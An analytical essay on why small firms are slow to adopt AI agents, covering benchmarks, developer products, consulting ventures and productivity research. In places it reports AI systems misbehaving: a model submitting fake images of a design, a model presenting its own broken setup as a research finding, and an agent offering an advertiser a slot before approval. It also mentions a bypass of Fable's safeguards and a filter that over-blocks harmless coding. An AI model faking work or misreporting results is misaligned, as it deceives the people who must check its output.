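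This is a serious argument, and it fits how costs are shared. One product would serve every employer, so each would pay almost nothing towards development, and fitting it to an employer would take only the few days needed to train a new colleague. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) adds that older machines automated particular tasks, so people replaced by the electronic calculator could learn work it couldn't do. An AI with general skills might be able to learn the new work too. If so, suppliers would be wasting their time building a separate tool for each trade.

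Models have made rapid progress towards this. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on a version of OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate ordinary computer programs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means one as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. An agent that can operate the programs may also still fail to finish the work. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reports scores of 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 had scored 31.4%.

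An agent with a login would let the contractor skip some of the nine components. It doesn't need a connector, because it can open the wholesaler's website and the accounting package as the office manager does. It could also ask the estimator about the spring discount. But permissions would get harder, because the agent can do whatever its login allows, including changing a supplier's bank details, unless somebody sets up a restricted account. The estimator's answer is useful next month only if the agent records it where it will look again.

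Running a general agent can also be slow and expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) relays measurements by Artificial Analysis, in which Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. At that price, 300 invoices would cost nearly $8,000 a month, compared with $600 for the office manager's 20 hours. The test tasks are much harder than processing an invoice, and a cheaper model could handle most of the contractor's tasks. But for a job that comes up 300 times a month, a good agent would probably write a small program once, with fixed checks, and run that. The contractor would then still be using an application, one written by the agent. A general agent makes much more sense for odd jobs that come up twice a year, which no supplier would build a tool for.

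### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the best-known measure of how close agents are to doing paid work unaided. It consists of 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed nearly all of the projects. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

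The best agent scored 2.5% on the index in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, put Claude Fable 5 at 16.1%, according to the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026). Anthropic's table lists Fable 5.2 at 41.3% in November, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the progress came from the software around the models. In the July tests, a second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back with complaints until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was up to $150 a project.

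AI could have been useful for such work even when the figure was 2.5%. Nearly half of the deliverables in 2025 were of poor quality and more than a third were incomplete, but a person might have finished some of them quickly. The best agent can now complete 41.3% of the index's sizeable, well-described projects from start to finish, but that doesn't mean it could do 41% of anyone's job. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or being part of a team. Each project also comes with a complete brief and every file the agent needs, so somebody has already done the part that the contractor finds hardest. The figure also doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same project.

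An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth trying first. The evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a deliverable, a small fraction of the time it takes to do the work. For a $200 project, a 41.3% chance of success is worth about $83, so a client gains if running the agent and checking its work cost less than that in total. The limit is probably lower, because the projects that the best agent of 2025 completed were mostly cheap ones. They made up 2.5% of all projects but only 1.2% of the total value. Clients would also have to check the work without a professional's version to compare it with, which the evaluators had.

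Another AI can't yet take over the checking. In July, automated judges overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of nearly three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D design, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the design itself.

The research institute Epoch AI tried agents on its regular work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six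 models, including those two, met the standard.

Epoch did find one task that it now partly automates, which is making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch removed the task from the test. Many employers may adopt agents in this way, one narrow task at a time after somebody has checked that the agent can do it, which is far more limited than hiring a remote worker.

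### Switching between tasks

Acemoglu doubts that agents can handle the switching between tasks that most jobs involve. The contractor's office manager might leave an invoice half checked to reschedule an electrician, answer a customer waiting for a quote, and then remember to ring the wholesaler before it closes. An agent might do each of these tasks well separately but leave one unfinished when it has to switch between them. The Remote Labor Index doesn't test this, because its agents work on one project at a time without interruptions.

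*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) comes much closer. It simulates 56 companies, each with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a handbook. An agent works a nine-hour day in each, combining routine duties with a project that depends on other departments, while new events force it to change its priorities. The agent passes only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 69.6% of days and Gemini 4 Carbon on 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models passed on fewer than 20%.

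So Acemoglu's doubt still holds for most models, but it is weakening for the best ones. A success rate of 69.6% is still poor for an unsupervised employee. If each day's result were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete a five-day week without a failure about 16% of the time, though few people would meet such a strict standard every day either. The model also had the help of a handbook, which many small firms couldn't provide. The contractor's procedures, for example, are mostly in the office manager's head.

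In another simulation, agents had more trouble with other people than with the tasks themselves. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 workdays in 60 occupations, with everyday tasks that are easy to carry out but depend on what colleagues want, know and have the authority to decide. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 11 models, succeeded at 84% of the tasks at least once in three tries, but at only 50% all three times. In one task, the agent worked for a television station that had to move an advertiser's show. On two of the three simulated days, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it.

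On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, 69.7% of those that involved relations with other people, and 61.3% of those that called for discretion or fairness. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so agents would probably do better on ordinary work. They also had 54 professionals do the same work. The average agent beat the professionals on everything except discretion, where it did no better. An employer who expects perfect discretion is therefore holding the agent to a standard that the professionals didn't meet either.

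More reasoning reduced agents' failures to act by 30% but their failures to refrain from acting by only 10%. Models with higher general ability did better on most checks, but general ability was a poor predictor of whether a model would keep information confidential. A better model may therefore still promise things that somebody else has to approve. Ordinary software can prevent some of these promises, for example by holding every quote until the estimator approves it. An agent that works in the contractor's email with the same freedom as the staff has no such safeguard unless somebody builds one.

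## Would adoption change if model developers sold finished tools?

Model developers have begun to sell some of the software and services that employers need in addition to a model. By late 2026, these developers were selling general assistants, packages for particular kinds of business, controls for managing agents and the services of visiting engineers. The main sellers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which has its own models and also offers those of the other two.

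### What the developers sell

A general assistant works with the documents, email and programs an office already uses. According to CXM, a trade site, Microsoft's Copilot can research a question, analyse data, edit Word and Excel files directly and carry out longer tasks in the background. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Anthropic's Claude Cowork also work across a customer's connected apps and files, and ChatGPT Work comes with every ChatGPT plan, including the free one.

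Copilot's list price is $30 per user per month, and many customers get 20% to 40% off, according to Foley's *Microsoft’s Q3 FY26 Take-Aways* (2026). If the office manager's time costs $30 an hour, a full-price licence pays for itself by saving one hour a month, so the subscription price does little to explain why a small firm would go without one. Usage fees are harder to predict. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that from 1 December Microsoft would by default charge smaller customers for some use beyond their licences. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and the dealer who manages the licences can set it to zero.

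Anthropic also sells bundles of instructions and connections for particular professions. Quartz (2026) reported that the company added 12 plugins for lawyers and links to legal software in May 2026. It has similar bundles for investment professionals and life scientists. A law firm that installs one doesn't have to write the basic instructions, but its lawyers still have to add the firm's own procedures and check the drafts.

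OpenAI's workspace agents let staff build an agent once and share it with colleagues. Administrators at large organisations decide who may create agents and which tools the agents may use, according to IDM's *OpenAI workspace agents target enterprise AI race*. Microsoft sells Agent 365, a control panel for agents.

The closest product to what the electrical contractor wants is Claude for Small Business, released in May 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Small Business* argues, much as Acemoglu does, that tools and training are rarely tailored to small firms, so these firms' use of AI "often stops at the chat window." The owner switches the package on in Claude Cowork, connects programs such as QuickBooks, PayPal or Microsoft 365, and picks one of 15 ready-made workflows. One of them compares the cash in QuickBooks with incoming payments from PayPal, forecasts the next 30 days, ranks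 overdue invoices and drafts reminders for the owner to approve.

This would help the contractor get paid. But none of the workflows named in Anthropic's announcement prices a rewiring job or matches a wholesaler's bill to a delivery note. Anthropic picked work that a bakery and an electrician do in much the same way, which is sensible for a company that wants one product to serve many buyers with little customization.

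OpenAI started its own small-business programme in July. TechRadar's *OpenAI wants to help your small business grow* describes it as mainly training, with some partner plugins for common workflows. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Kevin English, who owns a firm called Keg Built, said ChatGPT had saved at least 10 hours of data entry on one 30-page contractor quote. TechInformed notes that the announcement doesn't explain how the saving was calculated. On OpenAI's page for small businesses, a demolition contractor reports spending less time on pricing. OpenAI chose these testimonials, but they suggest that some building firms already use a general assistant to help prepare quotes, without a quoting tool.

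The most expensive option is a team of engineers who work inside the customer's business. The software company Palantir popularized this arrangement and calls them forward-deployed engineers. OpenAI charged at least $10 million per client for this service in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is charging at least $10 million per client*, which relays a story in The Information.

| Product | Who fits it to the customer | Price | Who catches mistakes |
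|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | The customer's staff | $30 per user per month before discounts, plus some usage fees | The user |
| Claude for Small Business | The owner, by connecting accounts and choosing workflows | No extra charge | The owner, who approves what Claude sends or pays |
| OpenAI's workspace agents | The employee who builds the agent | Credits, according to use | Staff, within limits that administrators set |
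| Visiting engineers | The engineers, with the customer's staff | At least $10 million per client at OpenAI in 2025 | Depends on the contract |

Buyers of the first three products bear nearly all the risk of errors. In its small-business announcement, Anthropic offers no compensation if Claude chases a customer for payment after they have already paid. TechInformed points out that the accountant still reviews the month's books after Claude closes them. The checking-time rule therefore applies to these products as much as to a bare chatbot, though a good approval screen can make each check much quicker.

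### Why a developer's tools might spread

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory gives one reason to expect more from model developers than from independent suppliers, because a company that owns both a model and its tools gains when either improves.

Developers can also reach small customers cheaply. The independent supplier in the earlier example spent $3,000 to sign up a customer and took 20 months to recover its costs. If a developer could sign up an existing subscriber for $100, it would recover its costs in less than six months. OpenAI (2026) reports more than a million business customers. Anthropic's package connects to QuickBooks, so it can reach owners through software they already use for their accounts.

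A third advantage is early knowledge of new models. A new model may make an application maker's work unnecessary, but the model's developer knows about it in advance. OpenAI advertises this advantage for its visiting engineers, who can build for abilities its models don't have yet. The advantage is probably real, but it is hard for customers to verify, and OpenAI's engineers have no more warning than anyone else if Anthropic or Google releases a better model.

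All three advantages lower the shared cost of a tool or the cost of selling it, but they do less to lower the cost of fitting it to one employer. Even with a free package of 15 workflows, someone would still have to get the contractor's discounts out of the estimator's inbox.

### Engineers who build for one client at a time

Developers' spending suggests they take the cost of fitting AI to each customer seriously. Between May and mid-July 2026, four technology companies committed about $9 billion to placing engineers with customers, according to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*. Google Cloud added a fund for partners who do similar work.

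| Company | What it set up | Money committed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Deployment Company, with 19 investment firms and consultancies | Over $4 billion | Hundreds of engineers |
| Microsoft | Frontier Company, a division of Microsoft | $2.5 billion | 6,000 people |
| Anthropic | Ode, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, among others | $1.5 billion | About 100 engineers |
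| Amazon Web Services | A new engineering organisation | $1 billion | Not announced |
| Google Cloud | A fund for partners | $750 million | Not applicable |

Some of this money may not be new. Sources told Directions on Microsoft (2026) that Frontier Company looks like a reworking of Microsoft's existing consulting units, and it isn't clear whether the $2.5 billion adds to their budgets. Part of OpenAI's total is for buying other firms. It started with Tomoro, which brought about 150 people, and in July agreed to buy Northslope, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). The Financial Times reported in October that Anthropic and the investment firm Hg were planning a European consultancy with hubs in London and Berlin (cited in Stanciuc, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*, 2026).

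An OpenAI project begins with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers and the engineers then choose a few workflows, and the engineers build and test a system for each one and connect it to the customer's data and controls. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices, where engineers would meet with clinicians and IT staff, find out which tasks take the most time, and build tools for jobs such as medical coding and getting insurers' approval.

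This is co-invention with outside help, and it addresses a problem that connectors can't solve. Forrester's analyst points out that much of a company's decision-making sits in spreadsheets, exceptions and the heads of long-serving staff, where agents can't read it. The engineers mainly produce a written account of how the company makes decisions.

Visiting engineers can also reassure cautious customers. SmarterX's *Three Years Later, the Same Three Barriers Are Still Blocking Enterprise AI* relays a post by Ethan Mollick about two companies in the same industry. One has used AI for 18 months, while the other has a committee that must approve every use. A consultancy that the committee already trusts may win approval more easily than a software salesperson would.

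But this work is far too expensive for small employers. Senior engineers of this kind earn $350,000 to $550,000 a year at the AI developers, according to the venture investor Tunguz. If three of them, each earning $400,000 a year, spent three months with a client, their pay alone would come to $300,000. A health-care group with 1,000 clinicians would recover that if each clinician saved $300 worth of time. The contractor, which could save $5,760 a year on invoices, would need 52 years to do the same.

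There are also too few engineers to meet demand. If Ode's 100 engineers worked in teams of four and spent three months with each client, they could serve 100 clients a year. Blackstone, one of Ode's founders, owns stakes in 275 companies, so Ode would need nearly three years to serve them all. Ode will hire more people, but so will other companies. The job site Indeed listed 5,330 jobs for such engineers in April 2026, up from 643 a year earlier, by Tunguz's figures.

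Anthropic intends the venture for mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build their own AI tools. It leaves the largest enterprises mainly to consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte. If Ode succeeds, it will bring custom tools to employers that mostly couldn't afford them before, though these employers are still far larger than the contractor.

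In November 2026, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that the ventures were still working out how to charge and how to hire enough engineers. Unlike a monthly subscription, payment by results would make the seller bear part of the loss if a tool didn't work, but the two sides would have to agree on what the tool had saved. That effort may be worthwhile for a hospital group, but measuring the contractor's 16 saved hours could cost more than the fee.

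The results of these ventures will be harder to interpret because their investors also own potential customers. The firms that back OpenAI's venture also sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and Tunguz expects companies in Blackstone's portfolio to become "captive" Claude customers. An owner may press a company to buy from a venture in which the owner has a stake, and such a sale would be weak evidence that the tool is good. But the pressure could also lead to useful tools, because an owner may know the company well and be able to insist on changes that its managers have put off.

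### From custom work to products

Visiting engineers could still help small firms indirectly, if what they learn with large clients ends up in products. OpenAI expects its engineers to "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and bring them to more organisations. Under a partnership with Anthropic, engineers at Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian IT company, are to contribute reusable skills and plugins, starting with ones for insurance claims and lending advice. Many software contractors of the 1960s similarly turned custom programs into packages.

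A client's procedures may be its advantage over competitors, which makes it harder for sellers to reuse them for other clients. Microsoft promises that nobody will use customers' data and expertise to train models in ways that make those customers less distinctive. Such a promise attracts clients, but the more strictly a seller keeps it, the less the next client can benefit from the last one's project. Sellers can reuse general parts, such as an approval screen or a method for testing an agent, without giving away anything important, but reusing a bank's rules for judging borrowers could help its competitors.

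Sellers may also prefer custom work because it pays better. Companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, according to Fortune (2026). A developer with few engineers to spare can therefore earn more from a few large projects than from improving a $30 subscription.

Some dealers who serve smaller companies prefer products. Wayne Roye, who runs Troinet, a Microsoft dealer in New York, told Millward that creating repeatable systems is more valuable than customising agents for each organisation. A dealer like this might fit a standard tool to the contractor, at a price between that of a free package and that of a team of engineers.

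### What happened when Fable went offline

Employers who buy everything from one developer also depend on it. In June 2026 they got an unusual lesson in what that can mean.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a few trusted partners for cyberdefence. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone.

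Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The damage to most employers was probably small. Fable had been available for only three days, so few can have built much on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working, as the company had promised in its original statement (quoted in Willison, 2026). Losing an established model would have been much worse. But the episode showed that a government can cut off every customer's access to a model within hours, for reasons unrelated to most of them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig,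 advises customers as well as developers to consider whether they need to check the nationality of people who use AI.

The model also came back with a new filter from Anthropic that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to the older Opus 4.8. A customer whose tool depended on Fable for this work would have had to retest it.

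Independent applications built on Fable lost it too, but their makers can switch to another company's model. An employer that uses Claude Cowork can only fall back on another Claude model. Ode is somewhat more flexible because it uses rivals' models where Claude can't do the job, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*. Microsoft argues that customers shouldn't be locked into a single model and offers them several on its platform. Tunguz sees this pitch as a way to tie them to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Both can be right, because a firm may find it easy to change models but very hard to leave the platform that holds its data, permissions and agents.

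Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a more complete escape, since their developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Many of the best are Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, were adopting these Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work. If Congress agreed, a contractor that rewires federal buildings might have to give up a quoting tool built on one.

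The companies in the report are large or technically skilled. A 20-person contractor is unlikely to run its own model, but it can benefit if a supplier does and charges less. It would then depend on the supplier to choose a model that stays lawful and good enough.

### What entry did to other software companies

Fear that customers would write their own programs brought American software shares down in early 2026. The fall reflected investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers have left. In June, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) described another danger, that Anthropic's industry tools compete with those of companies that build on its models. These companies pay Anthropic, their competitor, whenever a customer uses their products.

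On 15 June, Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, announced that it would buy Fin for $3.6 billion. Fin, formerly called Intercom, makes AI tools for customer service and used open-source models to keep its costs down. Tunguz presents the purchase as a sign of a "golden age of AI applications." He argues that employers won't want to choose models, test them and keep improving an agent for every workflow, so a few specialised suppliers will do it and spread the cost over many customers.

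Tunguz invests in software start-ups and gains if others agree. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, has a similar stake. Peregian Digital Hub's *The applied AI layer* (2026) summarises Levie's argument that most of the value in business AI comes from the work between the model and the finished workflow. This includes connecting each industry's data, testing the system on that industry's tasks and helping staff change how they work. In *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?*, the analyst Bersin compares models to the databases of the 1990s, which competed on features until customers stopped caring which one their applications used. Bersin's company sells an AI product for personnel departments that took almost four years to build.

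These interested parties have a fairly good argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly spend billions on visiting engineers if a strong model were enough. But the argument only shows that the specialised layer is valuable, and developers now want to own it. Fin's sale doesn't settle the matter, because Salesforce thought a specialised tool was worth billions even though developers sell general agents, but Fin gave up its independence.

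Customers can also lose choice when model developers buy other companies. Ode's business began with Fractional, an engineering firm that had worked with OpenAI for 11 months. That partnership ended when Fractional was acquired, according to MarketScale. Customers now have one fewer source of neutral advice on models.

For a small employer, the effect depends on the kind of tool. Anthropic's free invoice chaser may ruin somebody who sells one for $50 a month, but the contractor gains. No model developer has released a free quoting tool for electricians. Such a tool needs price lists and past jobs, which protects an independent maker. Earlier research on Amazon and Google found that the threat of competition from a platform's owner can lead other companies to shift effort to products the owner doesn't threaten. If that happens here, model developers' entry could increase the supply of tools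 for particular trades, but it wouldn't make contractors any cheaper to reach.

### Who is buying

Most of the direct evidence on adoption comes from the sellers, and very little of it concerns small firms. The Census survey provides an independent check on timing. It found that AI use among American businesses grew about twice as fast in the five months after early May 2026 as in the six months before. This faster growth roughly coincided with the release of Claude for Small Business in mid-May and OpenAI's programme in July.

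This is weak evidence that the packages caused it. Much stronger models came out in the same months, and the headline figure counts a firm that runs its month-end accounts through Claude the same as one that drafts emails with a free chatbot. A better test would compare small firms on QuickBooks with similar firms whose accounting software had no connection to Claude. If the packages matter, AI use should have grown faster among the QuickBooks firms after May.

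Developers' training efforts also suggest that releasing a package isn't enough. In the spring Anthropic held half-day workshops in ten American cities, each for 100 local business leaders. In September OpenAI announced a partnership with America's SBDC, a network of advice centres for small businesses, to train its advisers. Half the owners in Anthropic's survey named data security as their biggest hesitation about AI, and adding more workflows won't do much to address that concern.

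Larger employers that buy an assistant often don't end up with a finished application. Bersin's research on more than 200 companies found that only about 8% were building real business applications. Many bought AI as a sort of employee benefit and hoped for good results.

Copilot has the clearest sales figures. Microsoft had 15 million paid seats in January 2026 among 450 million commercial subscribers, according to Foley's *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (2026). The total reached 20 million in April and passed 30 million in July, according to Law's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (2026). If the number of subscribers didn't change, the share with Copilot doubled from 3.3% to 6.7% in six months. In October Microsoft gave no new total but reported that daily users had grown more than fivefold in a year, so many of those seats are in use. Seat totals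 are net of cancellations, so they don't show how many customers tried Copilot and left.

They also can't show how many of the new seats belong to employers that didn't use AI before. Microsoft's other figures suggest that many belong to its largest customers, since the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats grew more than eightfold in the year to October. A customer with 50,000 seats adds as many to the total as 2,500 contractors that each buy Copilot for all 20 of their staff.

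## Is the shortage of tools the main obstacle?

If a good quoting tool went on sale tomorrow, the electrical contractor might not buy it, or might buy it and gain nothing. Many researchers put less weight on the shortage of tools than Acemoglu does. They blame weak models, firms that are slow to reorganise, the danger of mistakes, ignorance of what AI is good for, or the law. Many employers just say that AI doesn't apply to their business.

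### Models that can't learn on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls it "cope" to say that AI is already valuable and just takes time to spread. He argues that companies hire people constantly, even though good applicants are hard to identify and bad hires are costly. An AI with human-like abilities would be easier to take on, because it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. A firm that had vetted one copy could also start as many more as it wanted. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thinks firms would readily spend trillions on such an AI. They spend far less, and he concludes that the models must lack something. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reproduces an earlier thread in which he denied that stodgy managers were holding back America's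 500 largest companies.

Patel thinks the models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner with a biologist who had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objects that somebody would have to train it for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, then repeat the work for each new small task and each new laboratory. Employers value people partly because nobody has to build a training programme for every piece of their work.

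This is very close to the last-mile cost. Patel and Acemoglu could agree that fitting a general model to one workplace costs too much and still disagree about the solution. If the office manager could mention the spring discount once and the model then applied it sensibly to every similar invoice, the contractor wouldn't need a supplier or a programmer. This is the hope behind the drop-in worker. The written skills and memory that programmers now give agents partly substitute for that ability to learn on the job.

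Patel is less convincing when he infers from AI's slow spread that the models lack ability. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants join the economy immediately and that a human-like AI could do the same. But an immigrant electrician may have to wait for a licence before wiring a house. Even a local electrician relies on references, and on contracts and insurance that determine who pays if the house burns down. Employers have developed these arrangements for people over generations, and they have nothing as settled for AI agents.

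Revenue is also a poor measure of ability, because AI work is cheap. If a model can process an invoice for $0.25 and the same job takes $2 of the office manager's time, the developer's revenue is an eighth of the wage cost even when the model does all the work. Patel put the shortfall in developers' revenue at a factor of 10,000. But if knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, the $100 billion that Todd counted for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 falls short by a factor of 300. Patel had expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and the developers look likely to get there sooner.

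### Firms that have to reorganise

A capable model may not make a firm more productive until the firm changes how it works. A firm that adopts a general purpose technology first spends time and money on new procedures and training, which its accounts don't record as assets. Its measured productivity falls, then rises above its old level once the new procedures start to work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

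Suppose the contractor's 20 staff work 36,000 hours a year and spend 360 of them writing down rules, scanning delivery notes and testing an invoice checker, so output per hour falls by 1% that year. If the checker then saves 16 hours a month, or 192 a year, the firm needs nearly two years to recover the time.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for this pattern in manufacturing. Brynjolfsson is one of the authors. They worked with the Census Bureau to survey factories about older kinds of AI, such as machine vision for quality control, which about 23% of plants used in some form by 2021. They estimated the effect in several ways:

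- Among otherwise similar plants in 2021, one that used AI more heavily than average (by one standard deviation) had 1.33% lower total factor productivity.
- Within the same firms, heavier use of AI between 2012 and 2017 went with a fall in productivity of about 2%.
- A third method put the loss at about 44%. It relied on managers who didn't list a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, and assumed that such expertise affects productivity only by leading a plant to use more AI.

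The 44% applies only to plants whose decision depended on that expertise. These were about 3% of the sample, and less of their information was digital. The corresponding $11 million loss would wipe out the average plant's profit. McElheran and colleagues don't consider the 44% typical, and the direction of the three estimates is safer to rely on than the size of the largest.

The later rise also appears in their data. Firms that used AI by 2017 and were still operating in 2021 had grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker. Leaving out the firms that closed probably makes this result look better than it is.

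The early losses came largely from plants at least 25 years old. As these plants adopted AI, they dropped useful habits such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff, and this accounts for roughly half of their loss. Plants that make a few products in large volumes lost less. A contractor whose every job is different is more like the workshops that make goods to order, where AI often has too few similar cases to learn from.

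We can't tell from the study whether better products would have made the dip shallower, because its measure of AI use counts bought and home-made systems together. In some cases a better tool would clearly not have helped. Samila (2026), in *GenAI*, describes a business school graduate who reported a roughly tenfold gain in programming productivity. The gain then disappeared because product management and quality control couldn't keep up.

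*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why gains can stay near zero for years and then arrive suddenly. Its model treats a job as a series of steps. AI can do several neighbouring steps in a row while a person checks only the final result, but a step that AI can't do breaks the chain and creates another result to check. In this invented example, each of five steps takes a person 2 minutes, and so does checking each chain:

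| Steps that AI can do | Minutes by hand | Minutes of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| All five | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first three improvements save no time, and the last two save four minutes each. An employer who judged AI after the third improvement would reasonably call it useless. But a better model is only one way to fill a gap in the chain. If step 2 is finding the delivery note, connecting the AI to the firm's files also works.

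### Work where mistakes are dangerous

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. Electric power didn't make much difference to factories until they had changed their layout, their hiring and the way they organised work, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them and getting people to use the products, and argue that each has its own speed limit.

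The limit is tightest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complicated models are harder to test for every situation that may arise. Epic, which sells medical records software, made a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the warning was useless.

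Epic's ready-made tool failed because it wasn't reliable enough. The usual reasons for a shortage of tools, such as the lack of a market or a route to buyers, don't explain the failure, because Epic already had the customers and the data.

Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Acemoglu than their emphasis on safety suggests. They note that the systems that choose posts on social media use general models but still need about a million lines of other code. They also expect that AI makers will have to learn separately from each industry, and sometimes from each organisation, because so much of what firms know is unwritten. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists the "last mile problem" among the speed limits, along with safety, organisational change and laws. On this view, the obstacle Acemoglu identifies is one of several.

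The distinctive claim is that dangerous work will change slowly even after good products exist. The pace depends more on the task than on the industry. AI scribes spread quickly through American health care, a cautious industry, because a doctor can correct the scribe's note before it does harm. An electrical contractor might likewise let an agent draft quotes years before letting one choose the size of a breaker, because a mistake in a quote costs money, while the wrong breaker could start a fire.

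### Not knowing where to use AI

A firm may have a capable model and willing staff and still not know what to do with them. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning call this the mapping problem. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) reports their experiment with 515 start-ups in a training programme at the business school INSEAD.

All the start-ups got the same models and weekly technical lessons, plus about $25,000 in credits and software, according to Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. They differed only in a weekly one-hour workshop. The researchers randomly chose 255 start-ups to study how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. One of those companies had automated all eight steps of collecting payment from customers. The other 260 start-ups spent the hour on ordinary lessons in entrepreneurship. Over ten weeks, the two groups diverged:

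| Outcome | Start-ups that studied the examples, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 2.7 more (44%) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of winning paying customers | 11 percentage points higher (18%) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The revenue figure can be misleading because the largest gains went to the top tenth of start-ups, and a few successes can raise such a figure a lot. If ten firms each earn $1,000 and one of them grows to $10,000, the group's revenue rises 1.9-fold even though the other nine gained nothing. Also, only about a third of the start-ups had any revenue at the outset, and founders reported some of the data themselves. The extra uses and tasks are better evidence that the examples changed what firms did.

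This is the best evidence that a shortage of tools is not the only obstacle, since both groups had the same technology. But both groups could also build the tools they thought of. One start-up made a system that classifies work, checks it against the rules and prices bids, without hiring any technical staff, and went from no revenue to $40,000. A 20-person contractor that heard about this would know where to use AI but would still have no quoting tool.

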